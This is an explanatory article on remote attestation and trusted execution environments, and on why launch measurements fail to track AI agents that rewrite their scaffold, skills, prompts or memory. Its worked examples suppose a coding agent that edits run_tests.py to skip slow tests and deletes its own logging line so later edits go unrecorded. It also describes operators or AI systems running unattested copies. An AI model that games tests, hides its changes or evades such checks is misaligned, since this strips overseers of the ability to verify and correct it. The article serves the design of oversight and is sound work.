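# Remote attestation of AI systems that rewrite their own code

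## What does remote attestation prove?

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. A hardware component that the computer's owner cannot reprogram produces the evidence, so the distant party does not have to take the owner's word. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to any machine it does not know to be in a good state. The document, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9334, supplies a common vocabulary for the field.

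In remote attestation, the hardware records a fingerprint of the software, and the distant party compares it with the fingerprint of software it has already approved. This suits a program that stays the same between releases, but some AI systems rewrite their scaffold (the ordinary program around the model), their stored skills and memory, or the model's weights while they run. After such a change, the value of the evidence depends on what it originally established, which is less than people often assume.

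### Why asking the machine does not work

*Do you know what your computer is running?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, starts with copy protection. A streaming service wants to send a film only to a player that will not save a copy. The service could ask the player for its version number or a hash of its code, but a modified player can send back the expected answer. Ordinary internet logins rely on a secret that the other end keeps. That does not work here because the service is guarding against the computer's owner, who can extract the secret from the program, as happened with DVDs. "Trusted computing" moves the secret into a chip on which the owner cannot run code.

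An AI service raises the same difficulty. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) considers an operator that has told a regulator it runs a specific audited model. The operator's agent keeps a signed log of its actions. If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the log can still be complete and correctly signed, because the software in doubt also writes the log.

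### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash identifies a file exactly, but it only identifies the file. Two programs that behave alike but contain different build dates have unrelated hashes, and the hashes don't show how much the programs differ. A *measurement* is a hash of code, data or configuration, recorded where the measured software cannot rewrite it.

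A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If the message is altered, the check fails. By itself, a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the message. To link the key to a real processor, the manufacturer uses its own key to sign a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Certificates can form a chain, each certifying the key below it, up to a root key that the manufacturer publishes.

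### The trusted execution environment and its root of trust

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a protected virtual machine, whose memory neither the machine's owner nor its operating system should be able to read or alter. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, defines a TEE by three properties: unauthorized entities cannot view the data in use, change that data, or change the code.

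*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how processors protect a running program's data. The processor encrypts the data before writing it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using keys that no software on the machine can read, whatever its privileges. Intel's older design, SGX, protects part of a single process, often called an "enclave". AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside without changes to its source code. That makes them the natural choice for running an AI agent with a scaffold, tools and files.

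Attestation needs a component to take the first measurement and one to hold the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues use the term *root of trust* for a component that someone must vouch for because nothing else on the machine produces evidence about it. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. Each stage is measured before it can act, and it cannot alter the record afterward. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of TEE designs by Schneider, Masti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Intel, found very similar measurement techniques in all the designs it examined.

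Trusting the hardware root of trust means trusting its maker. Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, makes this point about the hardware supplier, and Sokolov remarks that attestation shifts the question of trust but doesn't remove it. The rest of the procedure works only if the hardware is secure, and attackers have broken such hardware before.

### Who does what

RFC 9334 names the parties. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result, for instance by sending patient records to the attester. An *endorser*, usually the chip manufacturer, vouches that the hardware measures and signs properly. A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements expected of acceptable software. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and a hospital with the right staff could be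 its own verifier.

Birkholz and colleagues also divide the attester into an environment that measures and an environment that is measured. The measured environment must have no way to tamper with the measuring environment or reach its signing key. This requirement matters a lot for an AI system that edits its own code. Even if the system rewrites nearly all of itself, the evidence keeps some value as long as the component that hashes the system is protected in this way.

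### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to send records to an AI service that runs in a TEE on a rented cloud machine. The details differ between products, but the exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. The cloud host copies the service's program into memory and hands it to the TEE, which computes a hash *m* of the contents. This is the measurement.
2. The verifier picks a long random number *n*, the challenge (also called a nonce), and sends it to the service.
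3. The service creates a fresh pair of keys inside the TEE. It passes the challenge and the public key *p* to the hardware and asks for evidence.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the challenge and the public key together, along with details of the processor and its firmware. The result is the *quote*: Sign(*m*, *n*, *p*, platform details), under a private key that never leaves the hardware.
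5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's published root key. It also checks that nobody has revoked the key and that the firmware has the latest security fixes.
6. The verifier checks that *n* is the number it sent.
7. The verifier compares *m* with its *reference value*, the measurement it expects from software it has approved.
8. If everything passes, the hospital encrypts the records, or a key that unlocks them, so that only the holder of the private key matching *p* can read them.

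Without the challenge, an attacker can easily replay an old answer. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes an attacker who requests an attestation while the machine is clean, saves the answer, infects the machine, and sends the saved answer when the verifier asks for one. Without the public key *p* in the quote, an attacker can relay messages between the verifier and an honest machine, as Educated Guesswork explains. The attacker forwards the verifier's request to the honest machine, passes its quote back, and collects the secrets the verifier sends. If the quote includes *p*, the attacker receives ciphertext they cannot decrypt.

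The usual purpose of attestation is to decide whether to send a program secrets. Intel's paper *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* presents attestation as one of the components that let a service deliver secrets to an enclave. ANSSI points out that the program is stored unencrypted on the host's disk before it starts, so the host could read any secret it contains. The secrets therefore have to be sent after the program has started and the verifier has checked it. In an AI example from RFC 9334, a manufacturer ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside a device and releases the decryption key only after the device has passed attestation.

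Sokolov ran a small version of the exchange for an AI agent and tried to cheat it. The test used a software emulator of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs quotes. One of the emulator's registers held a measurement standing for the model, and the quote also covered a hash of the agent's recorded output. The quote passed with the expected model and a fresh challenge. With a different model measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the reference value. An old quote failed against a new challenge, and a forged output failed against a genuine quote. The checks caught different kinds of cheating, but the results are not evidence about real hardware, because the test used none. The "model" was also a stand-in digest rather than a file of weights.

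### Where the reference value comes from

Most of the human work is in step 7. A measurement is meaningless until someone knows which software produces it, and Banks and colleagues note that the verifier has to know the valid states in advance. RFC 9334 allows the verifier to check a measurement against a single value, a range, or a list of approved values, but someone still has to draw up the list.

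The most demanding verifier starts from source code. In Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* documentation, a user, Alice, audits an enclave's source code and then uses attestation to confirm that the enclave on a distant machine is running it. But the hardware hashes the compiled binary, so Alice also needs a reason to believe that the binary was built from the source she read. A companion post on Educated Guesswork raises this problem.

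Reproducible builds close that gap. *Attestable builds* (2025) explains that they make compilation deterministic, so the same source always yields an identical binary. Alice, or anyone else, can then compile the published source, hash the result and get the reference value without asking the publisher. The paper describes the attack on XZ, a data-compression tool, in which the source archive that packagers received contained a malicious component missing from the public repository. Reviewers who read only the repository would have missed it.

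If the build is not reproducible, the verifier has only the publisher's word that the binary was built from the stated source code. A speaker at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source conference, warned that any trusted vendor can then supply the reference value of a malicious binary. The quote will match that value. A match confirms that the machine runs what the publisher shipped, which may be enough for a customer who trusts the publisher and distrusts only the cloud company, but it is little use to a regulator who doubts the publisher.

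Model weights are a harder case because they come from a training run rather than a compiler. Sokolov notes that when a model runs, parallel arithmetic on accelerators can give slightly different results each time. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. To rebuild a large model bit for bit, an outsider would need the data, the hardware and a pinned software stack. In practice, the reference value for weights will usually be the hash of a file that someone says they tested.

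### What a valid quote supports, and what it leaves open

If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that, at some time after it sent the challenge, a processor with a manufacturer-certified key signed a statement that one of its TEEs had loaded software with hash *m* and that the public key *p* came from software in that TEE. If the build is reproducible, the verifier can also conclude that the software with hash *m* was built from known source code. The operator therefore cannot pass off one binary as another, or run the program on an unprotected machine and claim otherwise.

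Attestation identifies a program but does not prove that it is safe. The program's quality depends on whoever wrote and reviewed it. ANSSI warns that a TEE does not protect an application with weak passwords or a database that attackers can query at will. An AI system's safety is even harder to establish, because an auditor can read every line of the scaffold and still not know what the model will do with it.

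The quote also doesn't prove what the software does later. A fresh challenge shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. Birkholz and colleagues say that the signed values may be much older than the signature, for instance values saved at start-up, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values still hold. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes a successful check as showing that the machine was in a trusted state when the evidence was generated, which seems too strong when the only measurement dates from launch. ANSSI observes that a TEE can add pages of memory after start-up whose contents are never included in the measurement. An AI agent could start on Monday from approved code, rewrite its scaffold on Tuesday, and return a valid quote on Wednesday containing Monday's hash. Some designs also keep registers that software can add to as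 it runs. But RFC 9334 notes that even when the measurement is current, the state may change immediately after the hardware signs it.

The quote also doesn't show how many other copies of the system exist, because it covers only one TEE on one processor. An operator could keep an approved copy to answer challenges while a modified one, on ordinary servers, handles the customers. The key *p* protects a customer who encrypts data to it, because only software that holds the private half can decrypt that data. It doesn't protect people who connect some other way, and it doesn't reveal copies that the operator, or the AI system itself, has started elsewhere.

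An answer could have come from anywhere unless something ties it to the attestation quote, as Sokolov did by including a hash of the output. This link shows only that the output went with the attested state. A third party still cannot rerun the model and expect the same text, because models usually sample their words at random.

If the comparison fails, the verifier learns only that the software differs from what it expected. The hash doesn't show whether the change sabotaged a safety filter or corrected a typing error.

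### Whom a TEE protects from whom

A TEE protects the code inside it from everyone outside, including the machine's owner. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes Intel's design as an attempt to protect a computation on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. The Confidential Computing Consortium's examples of unauthorized entities include other applications, the operating system, system administrators, service providers and the infrastructure's owner. Copy protection also treated the owner as the adversary and tried to protect the program running on the owner's machine.

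Schneider and colleagues sort the attackers that TEE designers consider into seven kinds: code in another enclave, ordinary programs, the operating system or hypervisor, the start-up firmware, peripheral devices, hardware that taps the wiring, and someone who cuts open the chip (no design in their survey defends against the last). All seven attack the enclave from outside. Schneider and colleagues count code in an enclave as a threat only to other enclaves.

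A TEE, by definition, prevents unauthorized entities from changing the code running inside it. A self-modifying AI system is that code, so it doesn't count as unauthorized when it rewrites its own files. The hardware will protect the new version from interference exactly as it protected the old one, whatever the new version does.

Running an AI system in a trusted execution environment (TEE) may hide its changes to its own code from the operator. On an ordinary server, the operator can dump the program's memory, attach a debugger, or compare today's scaffold with yesterday's. A TEE blocks this kind of inspection because customers pay for it to keep administrators out. ANSSI explains that the host can read the initial program, which must be unencrypted for the processor to start it, but that this program can then fetch more code from encrypted storage. If an AI system writes its own successors,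 the operator may therefore be able to read only the first version. ANSSI doubts that the protection would hold against a targeted attack by an administrator, but an operator who needs such an attack to see what its own server is running has already lost ordinary oversight.

Whoever controls the host can still shut the virtual machine down at any time, and the Confidential Computing Consortium places attacks on availability outside what TEEs defend against. This is a weakness for most customers but reassuring to people worried about a misbehaving AI system, although it is hard to decide when to shut the machine down without seeing what is happening inside it. The TEE also limits the AI system in one way, by keeping the signing key out of its reach so that it cannot forge a quote with a different launch hash.

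The developer can change this default secrecy by including a logger in the approved software that records each new version of the AI system's code and sends it to an inspector. The quote would then cover the logger too. The TEE would protect the logger from the cloud company but not, by itself, from the AI system, because the two share the same protected memory. Separating them would require another mechanism.

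## Which parts of a self-modifying AI system are measured?

A launch measurement covers the software that the hardware hashes when a protected environment starts. Other parts of an AI agent also affect what it does, and many of them are added or changed later. For example, a coding agent might fix bugs for paying customers while running in a protected virtual machine on a rented server. Its model has open weights, which anyone can download, and the weights never change. But the agent is allowed to rewrite its Python scaffold and its skills folder, which holds short scripts and notes it has written about earlier jobs.

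Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, divide an agent into its code, model, adapters (small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model), prompts, tools and memory. Different companies often supply these parts, but ordinary attestation of a protected virtual machine treats the whole image as one block, so a verifier can't tell whose part has changed. Their system, Omega, hashes the parts separately before they take effect and combines the hashes into one identity for the agent. This helps customers who want to know which model and adapter the agent uses. But Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component will keep behaving according to its measurement, which fails if the agent edits the component afterward.

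### What agents already rewrite

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python scaffold while the underlying models stay frozen. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but this system relies on tests. A run starts with one agent whose only tools are for running shell commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting child agent on programming tasks.

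Over 80 iterations, the agent went from solving 20% to 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from real software projects. Some changes were mundane, such as an editing tool that could replace a single string rather than a whole file. Others changed how the agent worked, by having it make several attempts at a task and use another model to pick the best one.

The archive keeps every version that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but every version has some chance, and the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored below their own parents. An inspector who approved only versions that outscore their parents would have rejected those two and ended the lineage. One run took about two weeks and produced a new version roughly every four hours.

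The agents could not change the program that manages the archive and picks the parents, so a measurement of that program would have stayed valid for the whole run. Other designs do not keep this part fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two further systems that are difficult to attest. Live-SWE-Agent changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while it is working, so there may be no pause between versions in which to measure it. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces functions in a running program. The files on disk can stay the same, so even a fresh hash of them could miss the change.

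*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a robot-programming system from NVIDIA that does not change its model but builds a library of skills from records of its own attempts. In one task, a simulated robot found a radio on a table but could not get to it. The agent worked out from the logs that collision avoidance had ruled out its navigation target because it was within about 20 cm of the table's edge. It wrote a routine that tries other directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio. The library then gained a skill describing the failure, when to apply the fix and how the fix works. Some skills also include a code sketch.

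Before ASPIRE adds a skill to its library, a fresh agent attempts the original task to see whether the success can be repeated, and a coordinator checks that the skill uses only allowed programming interfaces. With a library built on other tasks, ASPIRE succeeded on 31% of unseen long tasks, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, object that the published system has no permission boundary, no signed record tied to an identity, and no authorised channel for changes. The coordinator's check places some limit on skills, but an outsider cannot confirm that it ran.

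An ASPIRE skill is mostly text for the model to read, so an attestation scheme that hashed only executable code would miss most of the skill library.

### Coverage, part by part

The table assumes an ordinary protected virtual machine with no extra measuring software inside.

| Part | How present systems change it | Does the launch measurement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Darwin Gödel Machine and ASPIRE leave them fixed. Robots that learn in use update them slowly. | Only if the start-up image contains them, or measured start-up code checks their hash. Never if the model runs on a provider's server. |
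| Adapters | Developers swap them. A system that fine-tunes itself could produce new ones. | As for weights. Omega hashes each adapter separately. |
| Scaffold code | Darwin Gödel Machine produces a version about every four hours. Live-SWE-Agent makes changes during a task. | The starting version, if it is in the image. No later edit. |
| Tools and skills | ASPIRE adds skills after it finishes searching for a solution to a task. | Those in the image at launch. Nothing the agent adds. |
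| Prompts | An agent with write access can edit its instructions at any time. | The starting text, if it is in the image. |
| Memory | It changes during ordinary use. | At most its initial contents. |

Weights are the easiest part to measure if they stay fixed and are stored on the agent's own machine. Qin and colleagues point out that a hash of the weights is out of date after the first update in the field. Zhang and colleagues used models through their providers' interfaces, and measuring the agent's machine can't cover weights stored on a provider's machine. Qin and colleagues also note that providers replace models on their own schedules without changing the name. The example agent avoids these problems because its weights are public and stored inside the virtual machine. Anyone can hash the public file to get the reference value.

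Some designs leave the agent out on purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), for instance, measures a safety filter at the start and loads the agent afterward. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares more components with their approved versions before it runs an agent: the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). It stops if anything differs, but it does not compare memory. The comparison also happens inside the same process and produces no signed report, so a remote customer would have to trust the operator's account of the result.

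### Measuring Python does not measure the script

The coding agent's scaffold is a set of Python files, which a processor can't execute directly. The processor executes the interpreter, a compiled program that reads the files and carries out their instructions. The hardware treats the interpreter as code and the script as data that the interpreter opens later. A hash of the interpreter is therefore the same whether it later runs the approved scaffold, a rewritten one, or malware.

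*PubSub-SGX* (Arnautov, Brito and colleagues, 2019) describes a Python messaging service that runs in SGX enclaves. The launch measurement included the libraries that the interpreter loads at start-up, but Python programs load more libraries when they import modules. Importing even the standard threading module loads another compiled library. The team had to extend its framework to load such libraries after launch, when the launch measurement was already final.

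*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits the gap. A customer wants to run a Python application in an enclave on a server that the attacker controls, and will send the application its secrets once attestation succeeds.

1. The attacker starts a genuine enclave containing the interpreter that the customer approved, but configures it to run the attacker's script.
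2. A separate program, which needs no enclave, impersonates the customer's application and asks the verifier for the secrets.
3. The verifier demands a quote. The impersonator sends its own public key to the script, and the script asks the hardware to include that key in the evidence.
4. The verifier finds a valid signature and the expected measurement, so it sends the secrets to the impersonator.

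The public key in the quote normally prevents relaying, but here the attacker's script runs inside a genuine enclave and can choose the key. For one target, the script took 33 lines of Python and 76 lines of C. The attack worked against SCONE and SGX-LKL, two frameworks for running ordinary programs in SGX enclaves. Under SCONE, all Python programs that use the same interpreter have the same measurement. SGX-LKL loads the program from an encrypted disk, so the quote covers the framework but not the program. Gregor and colleagues say that protected virtual machines from AMD and Intel have a similar weakness.

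Putting every script, library and setting into the enclave before launch would solve this problem, but the host could then read the secrets that settings often contain. Packing a large library such as TensorFlow in with the interpreter also takes heavy engineering. SinClave instead adds one page of memory to the enclave while the host is building it. The page contains a one-time token from the verifier and the verifier's cryptographic identity. The hardware hashes this page with the rest of the enclave, so each enclave gets a different measurement. The enclave accepts its configuration only from that verifier, and the verifier accepts each token only once, so an enclave that the attacker has already configured will fail the check.

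The verifier can still compute the expected measurement. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so the verifier can save the state of the calculation just before it finishes, then continue from that state with the contents of the new page.

Gregor and colleagues argue that a complete measurement must include files and configuration, because either can change what a program does. SinClave covers both indirectly. Its measurement fixes the verifier's identity, and the verifier supplies the configuration. The configuration includes the expected state of the files, which the framework checks as the program runs.

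Compared with SCONE alone, SinClave added 1.03% to the running time of a simple Python application, 2.49% to an image classifier and 13.2% to the training of a small image model. The paper calls these overheads negligible, but 13.2% seems too large for that description. The figures exclude the overhead of SGX itself because both configurations ran in enclaves.

SinClave protects against someone outside the enclave who supplies the wrong script, but it was not designed to detect a program that changes itself. SinClave also outlines, but does not implement, a similar scheme for virtual machines. With that scheme, a customer could confirm that a coding agent started from the approved scaffold, but would not know whether the agent had since replaced it.

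### Prompts and memory can change behavior without changing code

A language model is a bit like an interpreter, since the text it receives affects what it does. Tallam (2026) makes the same comparison in *Layered Mutability*, where changing an agent's description of itself alters the instruction, while changing its weights alters the interpreter. Suppose the coding agent adds a note to its skills folder that it can skip slow tests before delivering a fix. It may then deliver broken code to every later customer, even though the hash of every executable file is unchanged.

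Tallam divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training alignment (the further training that shapes how a model behaves), self-narrative, memory, and changes to the weights during use. The self-narrative consists of role prompts and files in which the agent's character is set down, and some agents can edit these files themselves. Each layer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how often it changes (*μ*), how easily people can observe it (*o*), how easily they can reverse a change (*r*), and how strongly it affects later behavior (*c*). Tallam combines the scores into a "governance load":

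*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

The small constant keeps the result finite when observability is close to zero. The self-narrative changes most often but has a load of only 0.02, because anyone can read it and restore an old copy. The load is 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for changes to the weights. These results depend on inputs that Tallam chose as illustrations, not on measurements of real systems. The scheme has no separate layer for scaffold code or tools, which the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites.

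Tallam rates changes to the weights as the hardest to observe, because people can't read a weights file and see what an edit will do. Attestation would change the ranking, because a verifier can immediately detect a change to the file from its hash. The coding agent's weights are supposed to stay the same, so any change is a reason to refuse the agent. Memory is harder to attest, although people can read it more easily. It changes every working day, so a verifier learns very little from finding that today's hash differs from yesterday's.

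Tallam also ran a small experiment on what happens when someone restores an agent's original prompt. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini and began with a self-description that called for careful answers and acknowledgment of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A larger model, GPT-4.1, graded the agent's answers to five high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch when some of the monitoring data is missing. The score for the decisive style was 2.0 in the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so the fraction of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

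The experiment is too small to support the exact figure. It also lacked a condition in which the agent kept its original description and gathered the same memories, so the users' preferences might have produced the shift without any edit to the prompt. Whether the edit or the preferences shaped the memories matters little for attestation, because after the restoration the agent had its original model and prompt and still behaved differently. A hash of its memory would have shown a difference, but the verifier would have needed a reference value for acceptable memories, and it is hard to see who could supply one.

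### Fixing the tools before the session starts

One way to deal with later additions that the launch measurement does not cover is to forbid them. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose this for tools in *Who Governs the Machine?*, and they call the idea speculative. The operator would list every function, programming interface and plug-in before a session starts. The launch measurement would include the whole set, which would stay fixed until the session ended. From one quote, a customer could confirm that nobody had altered the tools since a signing authority approved them, and that the agent had no others.

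Kurtz and Krawiecka acknowledge that an approved tool may still contain a flaw or be wrong for the task. They also worry that an agent might steal data by combining tools that are each harmless on their own.

It is difficult to guarantee that a coding agent has no tools beyond those on the measured list. Darwin Gödel Machine started with just a shell and an editor. An agent with those two tools can write a new program and run it, so its abilities grow while the list stays the same. The operator could prevent this by removing the shell or blocking the execution of any file the agent has written. But the agent then couldn't test its own fixes, and few customers would want it.

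How much a self-improving agent would lose under the rule depends on when it learns. Live-SWE-Agent makes new tools in the middle of a task, so the rule would remove its main feature. ASPIRE would lose less, because its 31% success rate came from a library it had already built on other tasks. An operator could let such a system learn in one session, review the new skills, and include them in the measurement for the next. The rule would have to cover text as well as code, since most of what ASPIRE stores is guidance for the model. The coding agent would work the same way. It could read its skills folder but not change it while serving customers, so if it found a better way to handle a bug, it could not save the method as a skill until the next session.

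The restart is quick. Bodea and colleagues measured a boot time of about 18 seconds for a protected virtual machine that holds one agent. Reviewing the new code takes much longer. At the pace of Darwin Gödel Machine, a reviewer would have to examine about six new versions a day. If the reviewer approved each one without reading it, a matching measurement would only show that the agent was running code it had written itself.

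## What happens to the measurement when the code changes?

A quote can contain two kinds of measurement. A *launch measurement* is fixed before the software inside the protected environment starts, so later edits cannot change it. A *runtime register* starts at a known value, and software adds to it while the machine runs. What a customer can learn about an agent's edits depends on which kind the quote contains and, for a runtime register, on which program adds to it.

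### How the hardware builds a launch measurement

On Intel's SGX, the launch measurement is a SHA-256 hash named MRENCLAVE. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, describe how the processor computes it while the host loads the enclave. The host uses four instructions:

1. ECREATE sets up the enclave and starts the hash. The first input is a 64-byte block that includes the enclave's total size.
2. EADD adds one 4,096-byte page of memory. It hashes the page's position and its permissions (whether software may read, write or execute it), but not its contents.
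3. EEXTEND hashes 256 bytes of the page's contents together with their position. The host runs it 16 times to cover a whole page.
4. EINIT hashes the total length of everything so far and closes the calculation. Only then can the enclave's code run.

Each page's location and permissions feed into the running calculation of MRENCLAVE, so changing either gives a different value. The calculation finishes before the enclave's own code runs, so that code can't influence the result. This prevents the code from forging its measurement, but it also prevents honest code from updating the measurement after a change.

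If a page is both writable and executable, the enclave can overwrite its own machine code there, and MRENCLAVE stays the same. The permissions are part of the hash, so someone who audits the enclave before approving it can look for such pages. The audit wouldn't help much with the coding agent from the previous section, because the agent's Python scripts are handled as data and it can rewrite them without any writable executable page.

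The first version of SGX fixed an enclave's memory before it started, so developers had to choose between a small enclave that might run out of memory and a large one that was slow to start. SGX2 lets a running enclave grow. The operating system adds an empty page with the EAUG instruction, and the enclave has to accept the page before using it. According to a patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list, the enclave controls the page's final contents and permissions. It can accept the empty page with EACCEPT, or use EACCEPTCOPY to fill it with data of its choice. According to another patch on the same list, a new page starts as readable and writable, and the enclave can make it executable with EMODPE.

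EINIT finalizes MRENCLAVE, so pages added afterward don't change the hash. An enclave can download a program, copy it into a new page, make the page executable and run it, and its quotes will still contain the same hash. The measured code must include the instructions that do this, so a cautious auditor could refuse any enclave that contains them, but that would also rule out many harmless programs that load libraries as needed.

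On AMD's SEV-SNP, the launch measurement is the *launch digest*. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the digest starts at zero and the firmware updates it for every page that the host inserts:

*D_new* = SHA-384(*D_old*, hash of the page's contents, page type, permissions, address, and a few fixed fields)

The firmware accepts pages this way only while the virtual machine is in its launch state. According to a note in the Linux kernel source, the command that finalises the digest also adds the starting state of each virtual processor. After that, the guest can rewrite any page it has permission to write, and the digest does not change.

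AMD also lets the host insert a page as "unmeasured". The firmware encrypts such a page but does not hash its contents. It still adds the page's type and address to the digest, so a verifier who recomputes the digest will know that the page was inserted but not what it contained.

### The extend rule

A TPM chip keeps a set of platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of them. It can only *extend* the register, which replaces the old value *R_old* according to the rule

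*R_new* = H(*R_old* ‖ *d*)

where *d* is the hash of whatever the software wants to record, ‖ joins the two strings end to end, and H is a cryptographic hash function. The result has a fixed length, so a register takes up the same space after ten thousand entries as after one.

The rule makes entries permanent because nobody knows a practical way to return a register to an earlier value. An attacker would have to find a *d* that hashes together with the current value to give the earlier one. Recording *a* and then *b* also gives a different value from recording *b* and then *a*. Restarting the machine clears the registers but starts a new record from the beginning of the boot process.

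AMD's launch digest chains hashes in much the same way as the runtime registers do. The main difference is that the host and the firmware build the launch digest before the guest runs, while the guest's own software extends the runtime registers afterward.

Intel's TDX has one hardware register for the launch measurement, MRTD, and four for runtime measurements, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which work like a TPM's, according to an Intel patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025). Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel (2025) has presented these registers as files. Reading a runtime register's file gives its current value, and writing to the file extends the register, so even an administrator inside the virtual machine has no command for overwriting its value. *virtCCA* (2023), a system that follows Arm's CCA specification, has an initial measurement and extra slots that the guest operating system can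 extend with hashes of its applications.

SGX and SEV-SNP report only a single measurement (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, *They don't care about this*, 2026). Edgeless Systems' product page *Intel TDX* says that AMD machines can still record later changes, but that this takes more work in software. The usual method is to use a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a TPM chip. A verifier then has to trust that program too, and needs to know where it runs. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) gives the example of Google's cloud, where the hypervisor, Google's software for running virtual machines, managed the virtual TPM. Google could therefore have falsified the virtual TPM's registers.

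### The event log

Nobody can recover the entries from the random-looking string in a register, so the machine also keeps an *event log*, a plain list of what it recorded and in what order. In firmware code from Intel (2025), a single function hashes data, extends a TDX register with the result and adds an entry to the log.

The verifier requests the log along with the quote. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in order, and compares the result with the register value in the quote. If they match, the log lists the entries that produced that value. The log can be stored in ordinary memory or handled by an attacker, because deleting, adding, altering or reordering an entry would change the computed value. An attacker can still withhold the whole log, but a well-designed verifier would treat that as a failed check.

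### The coding agent in three cases

Suppose the coding agent uses a script, run_tests.py, to run a customer's tests before delivering a fix. The agent rewrites the script to skip any test that takes more than ten seconds. The hashes below are invented and cut to four digits. The approved image has the launch measurement 7c1e, and a runtime register reserved for scripts starts at 0000.

| Case | Launch measurement | Script register | What the customer can tell |
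|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the script silently | 7c1e | 0000 | Nothing has visibly changed |
| The agent restarts from a new image | b306 | 0000 | The image differs from the approved one |
| The agent's new scripts go into the register before they run | 7c1e | c05b | Which scripts the log lists, and in what order |

If the script changes and no instruction triggers a new measurement, the hardware answers the customer's next challenge with a new signature on the old measurements, so every check still passes.

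In the restart case, the operator builds a new image containing the edited script and starts a new virtual machine from it. The launch measurement changes to b306, and a customer who expects 7c1e will refuse to send anything. The new version also cannot decrypt any data that the old one encrypted under a key tied to 7c1e. But if the agent keeps its scripts on a separate disk outside the measured image, the restarted machine will report 7c1e again.

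To accept b306, the customer needs a reason to believe that it corresponds to source code someone has reviewed. This is hard to establish even for ordinary software. Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the measurements of only 10 out of 115 TEE deployments, and three of those required non-public information from the developers. Another 88 lacked either source code or a reference measurement to compare with. An agent that restarts as a new image several times a day would have to publish everything needed for a matching build each time, and few human teams do this for even one image.

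In the register case, something hashes each new script and extends the register before the script runs. The edited run_tests.py has the hash e90d, and a script that the agent writes later has the hash 3c77:

- H(0000 ‖ e90d) = 1fa6
- H(1fa6 ‖ 3c77) = c05b

The quote contains c05b, and the log lists e90d and 3c77. If the operator removes the first entry to hide the edit, the customer's replay gives H(0000 ‖ 3c77) = 88f2, which doesn't match c05b. If the agent restores the original script, the log gains a third entry and the record of the edit remains.

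Nobody could have predicted the value c05b, because the agent wrote the scripts during its work and a different order of jobs would have produced a different number. The customer therefore has no reference value to compare with the register and has to judge the entries one by one. The customer can ask for a copy of the edited run_tests.py, confirm that it hashes to e90d, and then read it or have someone else read it. The register guarantees that the copy is the script on record, but reading it still takes as long as it would without attestation.

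### The self-reporting problem

The register case assumed that something hashes every script before it runs. The agent's scaffold is the obvious place to do this because it already launches the scripts, but the agent can rewrite the scaffold and delete the line that extends the register in one edit. After that, the quote will contain c05b however many scripts the agent writes. The log stops at the same point, so it will still match the quote. A verifier therefore can't tell from the quote and log whether the agent has stopped changing its code or only stopped recording the changes.

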